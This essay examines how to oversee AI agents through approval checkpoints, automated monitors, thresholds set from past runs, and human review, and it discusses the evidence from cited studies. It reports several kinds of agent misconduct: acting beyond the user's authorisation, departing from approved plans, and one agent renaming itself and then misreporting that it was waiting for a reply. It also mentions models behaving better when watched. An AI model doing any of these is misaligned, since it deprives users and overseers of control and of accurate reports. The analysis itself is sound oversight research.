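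### Steps that can't be undone

All these calculations assume that an error only wastes time. That is true of a badly cropped image, but not of a payment to the wrong account or a confidential file sent to a stranger. Nobody can redo those steps, so no value of r can describe the effort of redoing them.

Suppose the agent ordering factory parts makes an error on 0.5% of steps, and step 20 is the payment. The spacing rule would put the first check after step 35, when the money has already gone. There is a 9.5% chance that the agent gets at least one of the first 20 steps wrong. An irreversible step therefore needs a checkpoint immediately before it, even if the spacing rule puts the next one later. Zhou and colleagues also suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

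At that checkpoint the reviewer has to check the action itself, including the account number and the amount, and the earlier steps it depends on, such as working out the quantities. It helps to put the reversible work first. If the agent prepares three orders before paying for any of them, one careful check can cover all three.

For most agents, such checks would be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models were irreversible. The estimate is rough because an AI model judged each action on its own. The share will be far higher for an agent whose job is to send emails.

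Many developers already put approval at these points. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines published "loops", the instructions that keep a coding agent working without a person prompting each step. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mainly before destructive or financial actions and those that affect live systems or outsiders. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have independently arrived at similar designs, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the person approve the action as proposed, or take back control and change its details first.

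Letting the agent decide when to ask is risky. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. In 276 reports, or 4.2%, the agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, while 81 reports, or 1.2%, complained of needless questions. These counts show that agents skip important questions often enough to cause trouble. They don't show how often agents make each mistake, because people are probably more likely to complain about lost data than about an unnecessary question. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) bases a test for agents on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. An approval gate holds the action back even if the agent sees no reason to ask.

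### Why an approved plan isn't enough

Having someone approve the whole plan in advance would let a company avoid these interruptions only if the agent then followed the plan, and agents often don't.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans for web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks, then carry them out. The plan stayed in the agent's instructions, but no software enforced it. The researchers counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

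Agents were much less likely to follow longer plans faithfully. With the model Qwen3.6 on a set of web tasks called Mind2Web, 32% of runs were faithful for plans of four or five steps, 18% for six or seven, and 9% for eight to ten. If the agent independently had a 77% chance of carrying out each step in its planned position, the figures would be similar, at about 31%, 18% and 10%. The decline was less regular for some other models and tasks.

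The measure is strict, and an agent may have a good reason to change its plan after discovering something new. But the reviewer approved only the original plan, and won't know about the change unless someone checks.

Software can enforce a plan by giving the agent one step at a time or handing each part to a separate worker. When Oota and colleagues did this, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. Some of the gain may have come from features other than following the plan. For example, one version carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result, an approach unsuited to tasks such as making payments.

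Even a plan that the agent follows faithfully can go wrong, as the September cleanup did. The agent's log can also be wrong. In the eight-person study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was that the action in the log did not match what had happened on the screen. One log recorded a click on 4 July as the start of a trip when the agent had selected 9 July. A reviewer at a checkpoint therefore needs to see the actual state of the work as well as the plan and the log.

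### How often agents pause in practice

The most detailed survey of deployed agents, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), dates from the second half of 2025. Developers reported that, of 60 systems in production or pilot use, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In interviews, developers said they limited the steps because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs caused delays. In 16 of 20 case studies, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks themselves. Some systems that served outside customers also required human approval at critical steps.

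Limits of this size make sense for an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. It would complete five steps without error 77% of the time, and ten steps without error 60% of the time. But Pan and colleagues recruited some of their participants through their own professional networks, and agents have improved since their study.

Later evidence is patchier. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) describes practice at 12 companies, using a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Eleven had reached only level 1 or 2 in production. At level 2, people, tests or other safeguards checked the agents' output before it went further. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports on one company's software work, where each request took an average of 7.8 rounds of work and 2.9 interventions by a person.

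Coding agents can run for longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The typical figure was about five for novices and 12 for experts. Users may not have checked the earlier work before sending a new message, and the data exclude unattended runs. Time between stops varies even more. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than about 45 minutes.

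Some products now use a monitor to decide when to interrupt the user. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of the chats that use it.

Companies may be growing more cautious about removing human checks altogether. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The figures include plans as well as current practice, so companies may have postponed giving agents this freedom rather than taken it away.

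## Automated monitors that decide whether to continue

An automated monitor can check an agent's work every few seconds, which a person can't do. After each action, the monitor reads the record of the run so far and gives it a score, such as an estimated chance that the run will succeed. A rule then turns the score into a decision. For example, the run might continue if the estimate is above 50%, wait for a person if it is between 20% and 50%, and halt if it is below 20%.

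The rule for when to stop a run matters as much as the monitor's score. A monitor can rank runs well from worst to best and still halt far too many of them if the company sets the threshold badly.

### Limits on turns, time and spending

The simplest rules need no score and stop an agent after a fixed time, a fixed amount of spending, or a fixed number of turns, where a turn is one round of the model choosing an action and the software carrying it out. These limits catch agents that are stuck. For example, a program might request a plan in a certain format and retry whenever it can't read the model's reply. If the model keeps making the same formatting mistake, the program will keep retrying and running up charges until something stops it.

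The main toolkits for building agents include such limits, but developers can leave them out, set them badly or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit on one agent's turns won't end the loop if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. Their scanner reported 74, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. None of the 68 had an effective limit. Seventeen were retry loops like the one above. In 19, each round also lengthened the record, which might eventually become too long for the model's input.

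Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but the scanner could find only loops that are visible in the code. It would miss an agent that keeps trying new things without getting anywhere. Hou and colleagues studied code rather than actual runs, so their findings show where endless loops are possible, not how often they happen.

Turn limits catch some ordinary failures too, because failing runs tend to last longer. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this on coding tasks in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. A rule based only on the number of steps, set to halt about 5% of successful runs, caught 19.8% of the runs in which the model Qwen3.6-27B was failing. A small AI monitor that read the task and the last eight steps caught 30.5% with the same allowance for false alarms.

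Ordinary limits on turns, time and money do little to prevent fast damage. The September cleanup took a single command and less than two minutes, so these limits would not have stopped it. A limit on the number of deletions might have, if another program had been counting them.

### Setting a threshold from past runs

A monitor that halts a run whenever its estimated chance of success drops below 1% can lose far more than 1% of the runs that would have succeeded, even if every estimate is accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, worked out here for 10,000 runs. In 9,900 of them the chance of success is 0.5%, and in the other 100 it is 50%, so each group produces about 50 successes. The monitor halts all 9,900 runs in the first group and loses about half of all the successes.

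E-valuator, the method in their paper, avoids this by setting the threshold from past runs. It works with any monitor that gives a score after each action. A company needs a few hundred past runs, each with its scores and a label showing whether the final result was right.

The first step is to learn how the scores of failing runs differ from those of successful ones. Using half of the past runs, E-valuator trains a simple statistical model for each point in a run. The model estimates, from the scores so far, the chance p that the run will succeed. If a share s of past runs succeeded, the scores are likelier in a failing run than in a successful one by a factor of

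(1 − p)/p × s/(1 − s)

For example, if 70% of past runs succeeded and p has fallen to 40%, the ratio is 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5, which means that scores like these occur 3.5 times as often in failing runs as in successful ones.

The second step sets the threshold, using only the successful runs from the other half. E-valuator lists the highest ratio each run reached, because a run halts the first time its ratio crosses the threshold. It then sets the threshold near the top of this list. Suppose the company has 100 successful runs and wants to be 95% confident of halting no more than 10% of future successful runs. The threshold is then the fifth-highest ratio on the list, which only four of the 100 runs exceeded. E-valuator allows four rather than ten in case these 100 runs were unusually smooth.

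Finally, E-valuator computes the ratio after every action of a new run and halts the run if the ratio passes the threshold. The second step is needed because E-valuator has to estimate the ratio from limited data. If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, like the gambler's money described earlier, and the company could skip that step and halt at a ratio of 10. In the tests, a version that took this shortcut with the estimated ratio sometimes exceeded its limit on false alarms.

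E-valuator never halts a run if it has too few successful runs to learn from. It needs at least 29 successful runs for a 10% limit at 95% confidence, and 299 for a 1% limit. This is the rule of three again, since 3/299 is about 1%.

#### What it caught and what it cost

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of questions. One was HotpotQA, where an agent has to look up and combine several facts. After each step, a second AI model estimated the chance of success. With the limit on false alarms set at 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and halted 31% of good ones. Halting whenever the raw estimate fell below 40% caught 84% of failing runs but also halted 60% of good ones.

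Losing 31% of good runs is still a lot. The scores themselves were weak. Using them to tell a failing run from a successful one would give the right answer only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. E-valuator can make better use of such scores but can't add information they lack.

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 got 57% of the problems right without a monitor. With E-valuator halting some attempts early, it got 49% right and used 16% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. That is a loss of 80 right answers per 1,000 problems, or about one in seven of the right answers it got without the monitor. Skipping one problem in seven at random would have lost about as many right answers and saved about 14% of the tokens, so the monitor was barely better than that as a way to save money. The alternatives that Sadhuka and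 colleagues tested were worse, since they lost a similar number of right answers and still used more than 98% of the tokens.

The trade could still be worthwhile if failing runs did real harm. But E-valuator's labels record only whether the final answer was right, so it treats harmless and disastrous wrong answers the same way.

### A simpler rule, and better scores

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler rule that raises an alarm as soon as the score itself falls below a fixed threshold, also set from labelled past examples. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics answers and on chats that sometimes turned harmful.

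The simple rule and E-valuator both kept false alarms within the chosen limits, except for the version of E-valuator that skips the second step. E-valuator often caught more of the wrong mathematics answers, but later than the simple rule, which raised its alarms about halfway through an answer. An early alarm is more useful if the agent does damage as it works. However, none of these tests involved an agent that used tools, so it is unclear how much damage an earlier alarm would prevent in practice.

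Sadhuka and colleagues had also tried a single threshold set from past runs. On HotpotQA, it caught only 36% of failing runs, though it halted only 12% of good ones. The simple rule may have done better in the later study by Schirmer and colleagues because the scores were better. On HotpotQA, a general-purpose model guessed the chance of success, whereas Schirmer and colleagues scored the mathematics with a model trained to judge each step of a solution.

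Their own results suggest that the scores matter more than the rule for setting the threshold. When they took scores from the answering model's own confidence in its words instead of from that specially trained model, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, at a false alarm rate of about 30%. A company with a weak monitor will probably gain more from improving the monitor's scores than from finding a better way to set the threshold.

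Some monitors get their scores from inside the agent's model. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple detectors on the numbers a model computes internally as it works, and these could predict failure from the first round of a task. A company can require, say, that 90% of successful runs survive all the checks, and the method then looks for the checks that save the most computing. The method needs access to the model's inner workings, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

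A prediction made after one step partly reflects how hard the task is, so the monitor may halt a run in which the agent has made no mistake yet. Many of E-valuator's halts on MATH also came right after the first step. Stopping hard jobs early can save money, but it doesn't detect the agent's mistakes.

### Acting on a warning or on a schedule

Checkpoints in a multi-step plan can come at regular intervals, or a monitor can interrupt only when something looks wrong. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*.

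The LIVEPLAN system checks each action that a programming agent proposes against fixed rules, without using an AI model. The warning signs include editing code before finding the bug, submitting a repair without testing it, repeating itself without making progress, and spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase of the work. When one of these signs appears, the agent gets advice about its next step, usually from a second, stronger model. For the more serious signs, LIVEPLAN also blocks the action, up to five times in a row, but it never ends the run.

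For comparison, the researchers had the same adviser look at the run every five steps, whether or not anything seemed wrong. They tested both approaches on real programming problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark.

| Agent's model | Solved without advice | Advice every five steps | Advice when a rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
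| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LIVEPLAN did better mainly because it spoiled fewer good runs. Across the three models, the scheduled adviser rescued 99 runs that had failed without advice, slightly more than LIVEPLAN's 92. But it also spoiled 44 runs that had succeeded without advice, while LIVEPLAN spoiled only 11. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked to diagnose and correct a run tends to find a problem even when there isn't one. In one run, the scheduled advice told the agent to keep looking just after it had opened the code that contained the bug.

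Some of LIVEPLAN's lead over the schedule was luck, since an agent's results vary from run to run. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the problems where two unaided runs had ended the same way, the lead shrank from 2–5 percentage points to 0.5–3. The scheduled adviser also had no rules for blocking actions, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The study is fairly good evidence that needless interventions do harm, but weaker evidence of how much better triggered interventions are than scheduled ones.

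LIVEPLAN's rules led it to consult the adviser in 83% to 94% of runs. The rules work as triggers for advice because unneeded advice does little harm, but if they halted the run instead, few runs would finish.

### Why most halts can be false alarms

Suppose a company uses an agent for 1,000 runs and 2% of them go wrong. Its monitor halts 80% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. That means it halts 16 of the 20 bad runs and 49 of the 980 good ones, so only about a quarter of the 65 runs it halts were going wrong.

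The monitor in this example is reasonably accurate, but good runs are so common that even the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the bad runs. The problem gets worse as the agent gets more reliable.

| Share of runs that go wrong | Bad runs halted, per 1,000 runs | Good runs halted, per 1,000 runs | Share of halts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 264 | 34 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
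| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 50 | under 2% |

Researchers usually test monitors on tasks that agents often fail, which makes them look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. In the coding tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B failed about a third of its runs, and at the 5% setting, 76% of the monitor's halts were correct. If only 2% of runs had failed, about one in nine of the same monitor's halts would have been correct.

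An 80% catch rate is also optimistic compared with the 30.5% in that study. Even if the company's monitor caught all 20 bad runs, 49 of its 69 halts would still be false alarms.

A second, more careful check can remove most false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quick first check flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The classifier then reasons at more length about only the flagged actions, which cuts that rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions it misses from 6.6% to 17%. If a second check performed as well on the 65 halted runs, about 14 true halts and two false ones would remain, and two more bad runs would get through.

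The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which auto mode missed most of the dangerous actions. A monitor's catch rate depends heavily on which dangerous actions the testers choose, so a company should measure it on the kinds of mistakes its own agent makes.

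The other remedy is to make false alarms less disruptive. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of being blocked at least once. Ending the run each time would keep many long jobs from finishing. Auto mode instead blocks only the single action and tells the agent to look for a safer way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at one company, roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a blocked action. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

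Restarting a halted run can also undo much of the harm of a false alarm. Wang and colleagues set their monitor to halt about a quarter of good runs, then had the agent start again with the option of reusing its earlier edits. Only about 9% of the wrongly halted runs ended in failure, and the overall success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, though the agent used 44% more tokens. When the agent could not reuse its edits, the success rate barely changed. Restarts suit work such as code repair, where the first attempt has no lasting effects. An agent that had already emailed half of a customer list would need to know whom it had written to before it could safely start again.

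### What a monitor can miss

The guarantee from a threshold set on past runs holds only while new runs resemble the old ones. A company that switches to a new model or gives the agent harder jobs needs new labelled runs. Wang and colleagues trained their monitor on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, and when they used it on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the share of failing runs it caught fell from 30.5% to 22.7%. A model that can tell when someone is watching may also behave better in early or checked stages than in later ones.

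Past runs may also contain too few failures to learn from. If 2% of runs go wrong, 300 past runs include about six failures, and the next failure may look nothing like them. The labels can also be wrong. If damage takes a month to appear, someone may record the run as a success before then, and the monitor will learn to treat such runs as normal.

A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. An agent that takes this request as permission will attempt the overwrite, and a monitor that interprets it the same way will approve.

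This means a company can't assume that the two models' errors are independent, although it doesn't prove that they share a weakness, since the request might mislead almost any model. If an agent gets 1% of actions wrong and a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions on average, the share that gets through could be higher than the 0.17% found by multiplying the two, because the cases the agent gets wrong may be the ones the monitor is most likely to miss. A different kind of check, such as a count of deleted files, is less likely to fail at the same time.

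Some harmful mistakes can't be detected from the record that the monitor reads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced how 95 runs failed in systems where several AI agents share a task. The original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A monitor reading the record might have caught the mistake in that 72%. In the other 28%, the record held no such evidence, so a monitor would have needed another source of information. The percentages are approximate because an AI model did the tracing.

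The researchers also describe a run in which the evidence was easy to see. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A turn limit would have ended the wait sooner but would not have corrected the account name.

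An agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong in 31% of the 95 runs, though evidence of a problem was available in more of them. None of the responses removed the error.

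## Human reviewers and the limits of their attention

A person at a checkpoint may know things that are not in the record a monitor reads, such as what the user meant by a vague instruction or which customer is already angry. This knowledge helps only if the person reads the request before approving it.

### How often people refuse

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic and cover its own coding agent, Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% in August. The company was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in showing that people approve too readily.

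A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They probably read plans more closely, although users also routinely reject a plan to ask for something different.

Users' settings show more clearly that many of them don't want to be asked for approval. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

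People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, as jc-aiwiki summarises it, users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 or more, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn here is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.)

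Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions that some may just have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who disliked working this way may also have left before their 750th session. And users may interrupt to add a new idea, so experienced users' higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

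### One dangerous command among many

Measuring what reviewers catch requires planting errors and counting how many they notice. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

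The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

Developers working on their own projects may do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear whether the few who refused the dangerous one were reading carefully or just cautious. Still, a catch rate of one in seven is very low for a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. Requiring approval for every command would offer much protection only if the rate were several times higher in real work.

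The testers also added little to the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of those commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

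In *Plan-Then-Execute*, a study presented at the CHI conference in 2025, Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people work with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent did well when its plan was good and people helped carry it out. But people easily trusted plans that looked plausible, even when the plans were wrong.

### When the reviewer has worked with the agent

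A reviewer who has spent an hour with an agent may no longer have an independent opinion of its work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data. Each participant used Claude Code for about an hour to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding the programme or ending it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

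They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

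None of the options was wrong, so the experiment measured deference, not missed errors. Accepting a good argument may have been reasonable when either choice would do. The sample was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. But the effect is too large to be luck, and it is a problem for any checkpoint where the reviewer is the person who has been working with the agent. If the agent misunderstood the goal early on, that person may have adopted the same misunderstanding without noticing.

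### Why attention fades

Psychologists have studied these failures since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

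Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings, and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. When people review agents' actions, Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

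However, warnings can keep people's attention if they are usually worth reading. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Google Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms, but people clicked past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when an instrument needed attention. When the aid missed an event, these students responded to it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds followed the advice.

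A reviewer can miss a fault in an agent's request for approval because the request looks like the last fifty, faults are rare, and the agent has usually been right.

### What a better agent does to the reviewer

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how a target's rarity affects people's ability to find it by having volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

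Suppose a person reviewing an agent's requests followed the same pattern and spent two minutes on each.

| Share of requests with an error | Errors in 1,000 requests | Caught | Missed | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 | 4 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 16 | 24 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4.8 hours |

The better agent is still safer, because three errors get through instead of 16 or 35. But the reviewer now works for more than half a day to catch each error. If the agent made one error in a thousand requests, catching each one would take about 48 hours of reviewing, even if the miss rate rose no further.

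The company also learns less from each approval when errors are rarer. If 10% of requests contain an error, a reviewer's approval lowers the chance of an error in that request to 1.7%, while if 1% do, approval lowers it to 0.3%. The review takes two minutes in both cases, but the reduction in risk is less than a tenth as large in the second.

These figures come from pictures of luggage, and people reviewing commands might do better or worse. The testers in Anthropic's study did much worse, but they probably spent only seconds on each request.

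Whether to drop a check that rarely catches an error depends on how much harm the error would do. Forty-eight hours of review is well worth spending to prevent the deletion of 48,000 files, but not to catch one misspelled street name.

### Twenty agents

Suppose a company runs 20 agents and each asks for approval every ten minutes. That makes 120 requests an hour. If a proper review takes two minutes, each hour's requests take four hours to review, so the company needs four people reviewing without a break.

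If 20 agents each need a review after every ten minutes of work, a single reviewer has to either keep the reviews short or make the agents wait. The reviewer can keep up by spending 30 seconds on each request. At two minutes per request, reviewing all 20 agents takes 40 minutes, so each agent works for ten minutes and then waits for thirty. At that pace, one person can keep up with five agents.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees worked with interactively did six hours of work for every hour of human work. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (quoted in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

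*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that these agent sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for someone to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez instead describes the 80% as a share of delays. Fortin's version fits better with *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), which reads the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting than working. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little, so a company that hurries its reviewers to keep the agents working may be saving agent time, which is cheaper than the reviewers' time.

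In Fortin's account, one engineer compared the work to looking after a child who sounds as alarmed about a juice box as about a cut finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the reviewer has to read each one to learn which can wait. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Hochstein sees it as an example of what automation researchers have argued since the early 1980s, that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

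### How one person supervised dozens of agents

One person can supervise more work than they could read when something else checks it, as in Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software verify a mathematical proof step by step. Reading those lines at one per second, without sleeping, would have taken the researcher 150 days.

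People occasionally commented on priorities during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They did not need to check the steps of the proof because Lean would reject a faulty one, whoever wrote it. A person still had to confirm that the agents were proving the right theorem, but one line is short enough to check very carefully.

Coordination was harder, and early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Later attempts used a platform that split the theorem into smaller statements, recorded which were still unproved, and kept each in a separate file. A supervisor can use a record like that to check the state of the project without reading dozens of conversations.

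In November, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent assigned work to the other 999. Anthropic gave them a head start by providing a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier run. At one request every ten minutes, the team would have needed 200 full-time human reviewers. Instead, each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. A grader checked the submitted proofs.

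Similarly, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, without active human intervention, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Other software can test a compiler, and this one could build Linux.

Most work has no such test. No program can certify that a market report is right or that a supplier will deliver, and neither project let its agents send emails or spend money as part of the job. One engineer in Anthropic's account of auto mode makes a similar distinction. He runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to, but when the agent reviews another person's code for him, he goes back to approving each review before it goes out.

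### What helps

The best-supported remedy is to ask reviewers less often and about more important things. Anthropic's testers got worse at reviewing as requests accumulated, its users rejected plans far more often than single commands, and browser users heeded the warnings that were usually right. None of this evidence comes from an experiment that randomly gave some people fewer requests, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

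Adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%, according to Forkast. If the company with 20 agents achieved the same cut, its 120 requests an hour would fall to about 19, which one person could review properly in 38 minutes. The remaining requests would probably take longer than average to review, since they reach outside the sandbox. Monitors can also filter what people see, though a reviewer who knows that a monitor has already approved a request may read it less carefully.

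Another remedy is to show the reviewer what will change. A log of the September cleanup would have listed a script and thousands of deletions, while a comparison of the live project before and after the first junction would have shown about 79 missing files. Anthropic has made a similar improvement by giving its classifier the current state of a project before it evaluates a command that could discard unsaved work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes software engineers relying more on evidence such as test results and screenshots. The support for this remedy comes more from incidents than from experiments, but it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

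Grouping requests into a summary saves time but can hide an important one. If 40 harmless changes and one dangerous one share an approval button, a tired reviewer will approve all 41. The analysts' experiment also suggests that a summary written by the agent will persuade the reviewer to agree with the agent. Ordinary software can produce a safer summary by counting files deleted, people contacted and money spent, and by listing separately anything that can't be undone.

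Some experimental evidence supports asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the agent's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 study of 199 people that designs that forced people to think for themselves, including one that made them decide first, reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Asking for an answer first takes too long for routine commands but suits a decision such as how many parts to order.

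Companies can also plant test errors, just as airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people detected rare targets better after short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback. With 120 requests an hour, planting one error per hundred requests would give about ten tests in an eight-hour day and 190 in a month. If the reviewers catch 27 of the 190, the company knows that its approval gate stops only about one dangerous action in seven. The planted action must never run, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the words on the screen. The tests also have to resemble mistakes the agent really makes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the tests.

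For irreversible actions, a company might add a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. If each catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they catch 25%. People who share a task often don't check independently, however. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs of students in the simulated cockpit were no better than individuals at catching the aid's mistakes.

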